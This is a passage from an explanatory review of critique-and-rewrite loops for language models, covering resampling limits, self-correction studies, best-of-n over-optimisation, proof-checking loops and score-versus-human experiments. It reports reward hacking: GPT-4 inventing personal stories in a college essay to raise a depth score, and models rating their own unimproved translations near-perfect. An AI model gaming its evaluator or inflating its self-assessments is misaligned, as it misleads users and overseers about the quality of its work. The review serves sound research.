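With the rates from the example (*p* = 0.6, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2), the ceiling is 0.54 / 0.62, or 87.1%. Four attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would yield 853 good published drafts and 126 bad ones. That is more good drafts and fewer bad ones than the loop that repairs 30% of bad drafts would yield, and the bad share of published drafts stays at 12.9%.

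This result assumes that every task is equally hard. If the generator always succeeds on 600 tasks and always fails on the other 400, new drafts are no better than useless rewrites, and the bad share returns to 28.2%. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, solved problems from one mathematics set 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but the measured success rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

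Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined the consequences for code. Their evaluator was the modest set of tests that comes with a benchmark of short programming problems, and they used a much larger set to determine whether a program was correct. They generated at least 200 programs per problem with each model. The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts. As in the 1,000-draft example, the easy problems get a passing program early, and programs for the remaining hard problems are more often wrong.

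They also built a probability model and filled in its values for Llama 3.1 8B. It assumes that 58% of problems are easy and 42% are hard, and that Llama has an 87% chance of writing a correct program for an easy problem and a 13% chance for a hard one. The tests pass every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Each rejection makes it more likely that the problem is hard. These values imply the following chances for each attempt, assuming all earlier ones failed.

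| Attempt | The problem is hard | A correct program passes | A wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than correct. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, it is best to stop after one. These limits apply even when computing is free. When Stroebl and colleagues replayed the real programs and set the harm of a wrong one at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted. With milder penalties, some models could benefit from many more attempts.

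The ceiling also limits how much resampling can improve a cheap generator. For several weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling could match GPT-4o. These models are old, and current ones would find the benchmark easy, but the ceiling results from false passes, so it applies to any generator on tasks where the evaluator can accept its incorrect outputs.

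### What a critique can change

Using a critique to rewrite a bad draft is worthwhile if it is more likely to produce a good draft than starting over. In the example, rewriting repairs 30% of bad drafts. Starting over is better if 60% of new drafts are good, but rewriting is far better on a task where the generator always fails.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe repeated rewriting with two probabilities. One is the chance *c* that a right answer is still right after a rewrite, and the other is the chance *r* that a rewrite repairs a wrong one. If *A* is the share of right answers before a round, the share afterwards is

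*cA* + *r*(1 − *A*).

Repeating this step moves the share of right answers towards *r* / (1 − *c* + *r*), whatever its starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by *c* − *r*. Suppose rewriting keeps 95% of right answers (*c* = 0.95) and repairs 30% of wrong ones (*r* = 0.30). Starting from 60%, the share rises to 69%, 75% and 79% over three rounds, and eventually levels off at 86%, where new errors cancel out new repairs. Blind resampling is the special case in which *c* and *r* are equal, because a new attempt doesn't depend on the old one.

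Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models and eight sets of questions over five rounds. In each round, they only asked the model the question again and showed it its previous answer. The formula's predictions from a single round closely matched the results of later rounds. The test used no gate and no outside evaluator, and the models were small or are now old, so it supports the general shape of the curve more than any particular number.

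A gate lets most good drafts leave before a rewrite can spoil them. In the example, only 60 of the 600 good drafts go back for a rewrite after the first evaluation. But the drafts that stay in the loop are increasingly the ones that are hard to fix, so a repair rate of 30% in the first round may well be lower by the third. The 17.4% calculated above is therefore probably optimistic for a loop that starts with a 30% repair rate.

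Rewriting can also raise the false pass rate without any gaming. If a rewrite fixes a draft's obvious faults but leaves a subtle one, the draft is still bad but harder to catch. Comparisons between models suggest how large this effect could be. On short programming problems, Iyengar found that the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that a weak model's passing programs are more often wrong, because GPT-4o writes fewer wrong programs, even though the ones it writes are more plausible.

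For evaluators that give scores, resetting the threshold may remove the effect. Iyengar compared two generators using 19 scoring models. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed more of the stronger generator's wrong answers. With thresholds adjusted to pass 90% of each generator's right answers, only 9 did. Rewrites in a loop may similarly need a stricter threshold than first drafts.

### Why the best-scored draft disappoints

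*Best-of-n* selection releases the highest-scored of *n* independent drafts. It resembles blind resampling, except that the system compares all the drafts instead of stopping at the first one that passes.

Suppose a draft's score equals its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of five independent drafts scores on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.163 × 1.41 ≈ 1.64 points.

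Its quality rises by less, because of the regressional Goodhart effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, includes a proof that with errors of this kind

gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

When quality and scoring error have equal spreads, half of the winning draft's score gain is real. The best of five drafts is 0.82 points better than average, and its score overstates that gain by the same amount. The overstatement grows with the number of drafts. The best of 100 gains 3.55 points in score and 1.77 in quality. If the error has twice the spread of quality, the best of five gains 2.60 points in score but only 0.52 in quality.

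A perfect evaluator would have selected a draft 1.16 points better than average, so the noise reduces the gain by about a third of a point. Under these assumptions, the noise never makes further selection harmful, because a higher score always means higher expected quality. If quality falls as scores rise, some other kind of error must be contributing.

### The over-optimisation curve

To find out whether quality does fall, Gao and colleagues needed a great many reliable quality ratings, which would have been too expensive to collect from people. They used a large scoring model as a stand-in for human judgement and called its ratings the gold score. They then trained smaller models to imitate it and used these as evaluators to choose the best of *n* answers. As *n* grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, and its gain *R* followed

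*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

Here *d* measures how strongly the selection has shifted the answers away from what the generator normally writes. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* selection this depends only on *n*:

*d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Because of the logarithm, *d* grows slowly with the number of drafts. It is 0 for a single draft, 0.90 for 5, 2.43 for 1,000 and 3.16 for 60,000. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the evaluator. When *d* is small, the gain *αd* is much larger than the penalty *βd*², so quality rises almost in a straight line with *d*. The penalty grows faster, though, and eventually exceeds the gain.

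The slope of the curve is *α* − 2*βd*, so the gain peaks at *d* = *α* / (2*β*), where it equals *α*² / (4*β*). The gain falls back to zero at *d* = *α* / *β*, twice as far out, and beyond that point the chosen answer is worse than an unselected one. The best number of drafts is very sensitive to the constants. With *α* = 1, the peak comes at about 1,400 drafts if *β* = 0.2, but at about six if *β* = 0.5.

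Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, which makes the fit more convincing than if they had chosen the formula after seeing all the data. Larger evaluators had smaller values of *β*, and more training data also gave better results. A larger generator gained less from selection but reached its peak at nearly the same *d*.

One of their sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one the evaluator scored highest was "A sponge", with an evaluator score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scored of 100 described a tornado, with an evaluator score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scored of 30,000, a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on a single prompt can vary irregularly, while the smooth curve describes averages over many prompts.

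Chance can explain the rise but not the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, in which the evaluator becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. The gold score came from a model, so the experiment leaves out any difference between that model's scores and human judgments.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with newer models, including a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They also explained why the rise is a straight line. The best of *n* draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the average, and *d* is close to √(ln *n*) when *n* is large, so the two grow in proportion.

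Their main addition concerns the data behind the evaluator. In their mathematical model, the gain in quality can't exceed

*σ* × √(2 × min(*d*², ln(1 + 2*pM*))),

where *σ* is the spread of quality, *M* is the number of comparisons between answers in the evaluator's training data, and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point, stronger selection is useless because the evaluator doesn't know enough to guide it. More data helps, but very slowly. When *M* is large, squaring the number of comparisons raises the limit by only about 40%.

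The experiments varied *M* from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* selection reached. A curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 95% to 99% of the variation. A curve based on ln *M* did almost as well for the smallest evaluator, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-*n* selection, average true quality changes direction at most once as *n* grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call reward hacking inevitable, but that claim is stronger than the theorem, which allows quality to rise throughout.

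An evaluator can rank nearly all drafts correctly and still produce a decline in quality. Suppose it perfectly ranks 95% of drafts, whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 0.95, but gives its highest scores to the other 5%, which are worthless. The average quality of the top-scored of *n* drafts is then *n*/(*n* + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

| Number of drafts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
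| Average quality of the winner | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

The best choice is four drafts. With 50 drafts, there is a 92% chance that at least one is worthless, and any worthless draft wins. An ordinary accuracy check would probably miss the problem, because the evaluator is wrong about only one draft in twenty.

Since the curve turns at most once, Khalaf and colleagues can search for the peak. Their method calculates the best *n* from a sample of drafts that have both the evaluator's score and a trusted measure of quality. They also recommend softer selection, which favours high scores without always taking the highest. In tests with small models, both methods avoided the decline where it would otherwise have occurred. In some runs, the evaluator's scores conflicted with true quality from the start, and the best policy was to ignore them.

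In Iyengar's results, the better rule also depends on the task. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a set of evaluators was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting answers one by one. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% achieved by a single accept-or-reject call. With many drafts, the outcome depends on how reliable the evaluator's highest scores are.

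### Which results apply to rewriting

The formula for passing by repetition applies to any loop that retries until something passes, as long as the rewrites leave the faults in place. The fixed ceiling on resampling doesn't apply to critique-and-rewrite loops, because a good critique can raise the share of good drafts between rounds. But a critique can also raise the false pass rate, because it gives the rewriter the evaluator's reasons for rejecting the last draft, which a blind resampler doesn't have.

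Successive rewrites share much of their text and probably many of the evaluator's errors, so the calculation for the best-scored draft needs adjusting. If the evaluator overrates every version by the same amount, the same version is chosen, but its score is too high. A loop that chooses among five similar rewrites will usually gain less than the 0.82 points calculated for five independent drafts, unless the rewriting itself improves the text.

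The over-optimisation curve is the hardest result to transfer to rewriting. The formula for *d* assumes independent drafts, so a draft and its three rewrites can't simply be treated as *n* = 4. Gao and colleagues found that even training a generator against the same evaluator follows a different curve from best-of-*n* selection and peaks at a much larger *d*. They warn against using the divergence to compare methods. The proof that quality changes direction at most once doesn't cover rewriting either, because it relies on selection shifting regularly towards high scores as *n* grows. A critique could improve a draft in one round, spoil it in the next and repair it in a third.

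When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the evaluator's score, without using *d*, training and best-of-*n* selection looked much more alike. A developer can make the same plot for a rewriting loop by scoring a sample of drafts from each round with both the loop's evaluator and a more trusted measure.

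## Experiments with known answers or checklists

When a task has a known answer, researchers can check whether a rewrite is right regardless of the evaluator's score. This lets them measure how often rewriting fixes a bad draft and how often it makes a good one worse. Checklists allow similar measurements for essays and legal problems, although a person or a model still has to judge whether an answer meets each item.

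### The dispute over self-correction

Several papers in 2023, including *Self-Refine*, reported that language models could improve their own answers. Two others described RCI and Reflexion, loops that seemed to raise scores on arithmetic and general-knowledge questions. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced those gains to the answer key, which both loops checked after each attempt, stopping once the answer was right. Such a loop never changes a right answer, so even random changes to wrong ones would raise its score. The researchers ran the loops with and without the key.

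| Model and questions | First answer | Up to two rounds, with the key | Two rounds, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Without the answer key, the models turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. The wrong options in the common-sense test often look plausible, and an instruction to find problems may push a model towards one of them. When the researchers instead told GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its score fell by only half a point on each test after two rounds, or one question in 200. Llama 2, a weaker model, still lost about 20 points under the same instruction.

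Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first prompt can make a loop look useful. In Self-Refine's sentence-writing task, the first prompt didn't clearly say that every given concept had to appear, but the critique did. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, self-refinement raised concept coverage from 53% to 61%. When the first prompt asked for all the concepts, a single call covered 82%, and self-refinement lowered this to 75%.

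Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the wider literature up to May 2024. They checked whether each study had started from the best answer the model could give with the information available. Constitutional AI had not, because its first prompt didn't ask for harmless answers. They found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise its own answers improves them on general tasks. Models could usually fix an answer when given reliable feedback, so the weak point was the critique, as Madaan and colleagues' count of failures had suggested.

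The survey makes an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. A model asked to name politicians born in New York, for example, can check each name separately. Training a model to give feedback also worked, but often required more than 100,000 examples.

### Comparing models with people

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people under the same conditions. Each participant first answered a question and gave a short explanation. They then saw the question again with their answer and explanation, and decided whether to change the answer. No participant received a critique or new facts.

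In one task, participants read 908 film reviews and guessed the rating from 1 to 10 that went with each. In another, they saw 709 mathematics questions, each with an answer that could be wrong, and chose which of four lines of reasoning led to that answer. The third had 250 questions about the order of events in a text. The human participants were crowdworkers with no special expertise, about 10 to 15 for each task.

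| | Film ratings (mean squared error, lower is better) | Mathematics (accuracy) | Order of events (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
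| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |

People improved by 17.8% on film ratings, 6.0% on mathematics and 4.7% on the order of events, relative to their first pass. Every model got worse at film ratings, by between 5.1% and 29.2%, and changed little on the other tasks.

People had more room to improve on film ratings than the models did. Even after revising, the average person did worse than four of the five models had on their first pass. But room for improvement can't be the whole explanation, because the three best human raters started out as accurate as the best model and still cut their error by a quarter.

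The second prompt also explains part of the models' decline, because it presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and declined less on film ratings, though they still declined.

The researchers also had each model answer every question again without seeing its first answer, and compared these fresh answers with the revised ones ten times. On the mathematics task, revised answers were no better than fresh ones, and Claude's were slightly worse. Tao and colleagues conclude that "reflection" in these models is closer to answering again than to correcting errors. They write that no model gained significantly from revision on any task, but on the order of events, Claude scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% with fresh answers,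 a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of these models were old by 2026. An appendix adds two newer ones, but only for the mathematics task. With revision, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. Over five runs, the first drop is about as large as the variation between runs and the second is somewhat larger, so revision didn't help either model and may have done slight harm. The appendix doesn't show whether newer models would still get worse at film ratings.

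### What counts as new information

Tao and colleagues explain their results with an argument from information theory. A model produces its first answer from the question and its own weights. It still has both when it revises, so the first answer adds no information about the correct one. They argue that revision therefore can't reduce the model's uncertainty about the correct answer without information from outside.

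They measured the gain in bits. If the share of runs that give the right answer rises from 50% to 60%, the gain is log₂(0.6 / 0.5), or about 0.26 bits. The gain was near zero or slightly negative for mathematics and clearly negative for film ratings. They acknowledge that this measure puts accuracy and error on a common scale but isn't separate evidence.

The argument is weaker than it seems. The digits in a long multiplication determine the product, but finding it takes work, and someone who checks the calculation may catch a slip without learning any new facts. The people in the experiment also improved without outside information. The result therefore applies only to these models and prompts, and a model that used its second pass to check more effectively might do better. The experiment also didn't test a full critique-and-rewrite loop, because no separate evaluator gave feedback.

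A little outside information did help in this experiment. On the mathematics task, the researchers told each model whether its first answer was right, without revealing the correct one. All five models scored 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with unaided revision. Much of the benefit came from leaving right answers alone, which the models did at least 97% of the time.

Repairing wrong answers was harder. After learning that an answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 found the right one 41% of the time, Claude 37% and GPT-4o 33%, but Llama and Mistral only 17%. Random guessing among the other three options would succeed 33% of the time. A publish gate that returns only "fail" may therefore give a weak generator too little information to fix its output.

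A second model can help if it is better at the task. GPT-4o gained from seeing DeepSeek-R1's answer to a mathematics question, but only in the first round, and DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing from seeing GPT-4o's.

An evaluator can also have documents that the generator lacks. If the water company's evaluator can read the maintenance schedule but the generator can't, the loop will correct a notice that gives the wrong day. But giving the generator the schedule at the start would probably prevent the mistake and save a round. Kamoi and colleagues make the same objection to studies that use a search engine only to check answers, when the model could have searched before answering.

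### Refinement with a checklist

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested revision on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. Language models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers corrected them. Experts with doctorates reviewed a sample and judged 96% of its criteria appropriate. GPT-4.1 was the evaluator, and an answer passed only if it met every criterion.

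Each of the 34 models had up to five turns, including its first answer. In self-refinement, a model received no feedback and could stop before the fifth turn. In guided refinement, it was told which criteria its last answer had failed. The researchers also tried showing two models the whole checklist after their first answer.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, whole checklist | Fifth turn, failed criteria |
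|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | not tested | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | not tested | 98.4% |

Without feedback, no model gained more than 2.6 points. When told which criteria they had failed, most of the large models ended far above their starting scores, while the small Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30%. When models received feedback on only half of the checklist items, they addressed those but made little progress on the rest.

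Giving a model the whole checklist produced about two-thirds of the gain from guided refinement in both models tested this way. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing the criteria, and less from learning which ones the answer failed. The models saw the criteria only after their first answer, so the experiment doesn't show how many rounds a first prompt that included them would have saved.

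The guided scores may overstate the improvement because GPT-4.1 used the same checklist to give feedback and to score the result. Since most checklists came from reference answers, some criteria may also have revealed part of the solution.

In self-refinement, the models usually stopped between the third and fourth turns, although fewer than a third of their answers passed. More turns might not have helped. Models that continued for longer tended to score lower, and those that improved did so mostly in the first two or three turns. DeepSeek-R1 wrote far less reasoning after its first turn and mostly checked whether its existing answer was consistent, without looking for another approach.

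The averages include some successes. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points without feedback and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Lee and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A general claim that models can't correct themselves would therefore be too strong.

### Program tests

Running a program can give an evaluator facts that the generator could only predict. A failed test may show that a function returned 12 when it should have returned 10, and an error message may include the line where the program stopped. Huang and colleagues call the code executor a "perfect verifier" when unit tests fully specify what the program should do. They cite earlier work in which models wrote considerably better code when execution results were included in the prompt for the next attempt.

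Kamoi and colleagues regard this as a fair test of revision, because these results are hard to use before a program exists. They also report in their survey that CRITIC, a system that checks answers with tools, improved results on mathematics problems when it could run Python, but not when it couldn't.

These studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so they are little guide to how large the gains would be now. Tests should keep their advantage longer, because they don't depend on the generator's ability to notice its own mistake. But Stroebl and colleagues showed that many wrong programs pass a modest set of tests, and a rewrite that handles only the tested cases would pass too.

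### Proofs that must pass several checks

The claim that outside information is what helps is harder to defend for mathematical proofs. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a loop in which one model writes and checks proofs without web search or other tools. The model drafts a proof, then reviews and improves it. Given a separate prompt, it checks each step and reports errors and gaps, then revises the proof in response. The loop accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times.

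The loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5. In an earlier evaluation, the same models scored between 21% and 38% when they wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked the best. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the critique, because the loop also ran many times and used more computation. In an independent test on a university competition, the loop scored 94.5% with Gemini, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

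Extra reasoning probably explains some of the gain. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call, and Huang and Yang found that it nearly always used them all on the first draft. Each further call gave it more tokens. A fresh check can also turn up a false step that the model missed while writing, so the loop could produce new facts about the proof without any outside information.

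Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, had experts grade proofs from Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the loop.

| Problems | Gemini alone | Gemini with the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 basic problems | 55.2% | 69.5% |
| 30 advanced problems | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| The 18 advanced problems written for the test | 15.9% | 17.5% |

The loop helped clearly on the basic problems. On the 18 new ones, its advantage amounts to only two marks out of 126.

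### When the checker accepts a wrong proof

Passing all five checks is weaker evidence of a correct proof than it seems. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* that the loop in this evaluation returned a proof that had passed all five checks for 28 of the 30 advanced problems, and that most of these proofs were completely wrong. The experts' marks came to 24.8%, which allows at most seven perfect proofs, so at least 21 of the 28 had some fault.

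That evaluation allowed up to 100 runs per problem, which gave wrong proofs many chances to pass. When Dang and colleagues ran the loop once on each problem, it accepted only 15 proofs, and an automatic grader found 14 of them correct. The grader misses some errors, so its result doesn't refute the experts' marks. But the difference fits the pattern from probability theory, in which the share of passes that are false grows with later attempts.

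The evaluator accepted only one proof that the grader rejected. In it, the generator said that the proof was incomplete and claimed only two partial results. The evaluator accepted this proof in six of 20 new checks, but rejected it every time after the researchers removed the admission. They infer that the admission led the evaluator to check whether the partial results were true, but not whether they solved the problem. Huang and Yang's prompt had told the generator to be honest about incomplete work, so the false pass resulted from the generator following its instructions.

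Dang and colleagues say a loop is in a "cognitive well" when it settles on a wrong proof that both the generator and the evaluator treat as nearly right. They suspect repeated feedback is a cause, since each rewrite removes the faults the evaluator can detect and may leave the others. Their loop limits the feedback to a short list of mistakes and accepts a proof only after three separate checks have each given it a perfect score.

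When their loop stalls, it picks out unproven statements that the argument depends on. New model calls, which aren't given the original proof, try to prove each statement and its negation. If one attempt succeeds, the generator receives the result for its next draft. This result is more useful than an opinion about the old draft, because disproving a statement shows that the generator should abandon that approach.

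With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full loop scored 55% on the advanced problems. Without this step, it scored 34.3%, even though it could use as much computing on every problem as the full loop had needed for the hardest one. An automatic grader assigned these scores, but human experts gave similar scores to one full run with the same model.

There is weaker evidence that hiding the original proof matters. The researchers tried to settle each of 73 statements twice, once in isolation and once with the surrounding work as context. They settled 30 in isolation and 25 in context. They emphasise that 20 of the 30 failed once they added the context, but the totals imply that 15 others succeeded only with it, and a split of 20 to 15 could easily be chance.

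Newer models raise the scores considerably. Dang and colleagues' loop reached 87.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, for about $9 per problem, and raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 23.8% in a single call to 85.7%. DeepSeekMath-V2, a specialised system from 2025, scored 61.9% on the same problems with far more checking. Dang and colleagues report that it starts with 64 proofs, grades each one 64 times and refines the best for up to 16 rounds. They estimate its maximum cost at over $3,000 per problem.

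Dang and colleagues also compared their loop's evaluator with Luong and colleagues' automatic grader on 1,000 proofs that people had marked. The grader, which had reference solutions, agreed with the human marks on 59% of the proofs, compared with 28% for the loop's evaluator. But the grader gave at least 6 out of 7 to 32% of the proofs that people had marked 5 or lower, compared with 17% for the loop's evaluator. The loop's evaluator was also stricter with good proofs, rejecting 26% of them, while the grader rejected 6%. In a loop, wrongly rejecting a proof usually leads to another round, while wrongly passing one ends the search with a bad proof. When the researchers tried a version of their evaluator that agreed with people more often but also passed more bad proofs, the loop did worse.

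## Experiments that compare the evaluator's scores with human ratings

Essays have no answer key, so to find out whether rewriting has improved one, researchers have to ask people to rate the drafts and check whether those ratings rose and fell with the evaluator's scores.

### College essays rewritten five times

Jane Pan and colleagues first showed directly that an evaluator's scores can diverge from human ratings in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024). They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since superseded, and 23 personal essays from college applications, collected in 2019, before students could have had help from a chatbot. One model served as both generator and evaluator. The evaluator scored each draft from 1 to 10 on style, depth, detail and conventions (grammar and punctuation), added an overall score and suggested improvements. The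 generator then rewrote the essay. Every essay went through five rewrites, whatever its scores.

The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds of the conversation each role could see. The number was either one or three, set separately for the generator and the evaluator, which made four settings. With 23 essays in each setting, each model produced 92 series of drafts.

Twenty-three hired freelancers, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities, provided the human ratings. Each essay received ratings from three of them, who used the same rubric as the model. No rater saw two drafts from the same series, so they couldn't reward an essay for having changed since the last round.

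A third set of scores came from an "offline" evaluator, which used the same model and rubric. It read one essay at a time without the history, and its comments never reached the generator.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluator and people | The model judges essays differently from people even outside the loop |
| Evaluator in the loop and offline evaluator | Taking part in the loop changes the model's scores |
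| People's ratings of early and late drafts | Rewriting changed the quality of the essays |

The GPT-3.5 evaluator in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rewrites, the evaluator's scores rose and then levelled off well above the human ratings, which fell at the last rewrite. When GPT-3.5 scored the essays offline, without the history, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so on average it could judge these essays roughly as people did under that condition. The paper plots these results but gives no table of values, so the size of the gap is hard to state exactly.

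The gap between the evaluator's scores and the human ratings appeared when the evaluator and the rewriter saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. The problem was milder with GPT-4. Its scores were higher than the human ratings in the middle rounds, but the human ratings also rose towards the end.

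Conventions, such as grammar and punctuation, were the only criterion on which both the evaluator's scores and the human ratings of GPT-3.5's essays kept rising. For style, depth and detail, human ratings levelled off after one rewrite or fell in the last few. Grammar and punctuation have fairly definite rules, so an evaluator's scores are less likely to differ from a reader's.

In one of the printed examples, a student's essay about leading a choral speaking team ended with a joke about reaching the top three. GPT-3.5 was both evaluator and generator. Its feedback was that the essay needed deeper reflection, and its rewrite kept most of the essay and added sentences about trust, motivation and collaboration after the joke. The depth score rose from 6 to 9 in two rewrites. By the fourth rewrite, the joke was gone and the general remarks about leadership were longer.

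In GPT-4's example, the original essay offered advice about happiness and contained no personal stories. The evaluator's feedback was to add some, so the generator invented a lonely semester at college and then a lawyer friend called Lisa. The depth score rose from 6 to 10. An applicant who submitted that essay would be lying about their own life, but the human raters could not tell that the stories were invented, because each of them saw only one draft. The closer agreement between GPT-4's scores and human ratings is therefore weaker evidence of good rewriting than it looks, since the raters may also have given credit for invented experiences.

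### Shared blind spots or a shared history

Jane Pan and colleagues suggest that the generator and the evaluator make the same mistakes about essay quality because they are the same model. Rewriting then drifts towards drafts that both overrate. But the offline evaluator was also the same model, so it should have overrated those drafts too if this were the whole explanation. With GPT-3.5, its scores stayed close to the human ratings. The researchers never gave the two roles to different models, which would have tested the idea more directly.

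They also suggest that a growing shared conversation leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. This explanation fits the offline scores better, since an evaluator without access to the conversation couldn't pick up the misreading from it. It also fits the larger gap with three shared rounds.

A simpler explanation is that an evaluator may give higher scores to essays that follow its earlier suggestions when it can see those suggestions. If so, an evaluator that saw three earlier rounds should have inflated its scores even when the generator saw only one, but the gap in that setting wasn't significant. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because each setting had only 23 essays and a sample that small can miss a real gap. The researchers describe the effects of context as counterintuitive.

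The prompts may have contributed to the late decline. They required the evaluator to suggest improvements even for a good essay, and the generator to edit the text instead of copying it, so even a finished essay had to be changed. Some of the decline may therefore have come from forced editing rather than from optimizing for the score. Having GPT-3.5 rewrite the same essays five times without feedback would have helped to separate the two causes.

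### Rising scores without a shared history

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found a gap even without a shared history. Six models translated sentences from Yoruba, Igbo, Javanese and Armenian into English, listed the errors in their own translations and revised them, seeing only the latest translation or feedback at each step. A translation lost five points for each major error and one for each minor error, on a scale from 0 for a perfect translation to −25. The loop ran for ten rounds and kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

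A graduate student then scored 50 Yoruba examples from before and after the loop for three of the models, with a correct translation at hand.

| Model | Its own score, before → after | Human score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 → −0.52 | −15.0 → −15.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 → −0.03 | −22.2 → −21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.92 → −0.72 | −17.3 → −18.3 |

By the end, the models gave near-perfect scores to translations that the student considered no better than the first ones. The gap between GPT-4's scores and the student's grew from about 8 points to 14.6. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) suggests subtracting the initial gap, which leaves 6.5 points of growth for GPT-4 and 2.3 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was still a much worse evaluator than GPT-4. Its gap grew less because its first scores were already so close to perfect that they had little room to rise.

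One Yoruba sentence describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4 first translated it as describing four rats that had developed diabetes. Its next two versions changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but still described the rats as diabetic. GPT-4 scored the three versions −11, −10 and 0, while the human scores were −11, −12 and −11.

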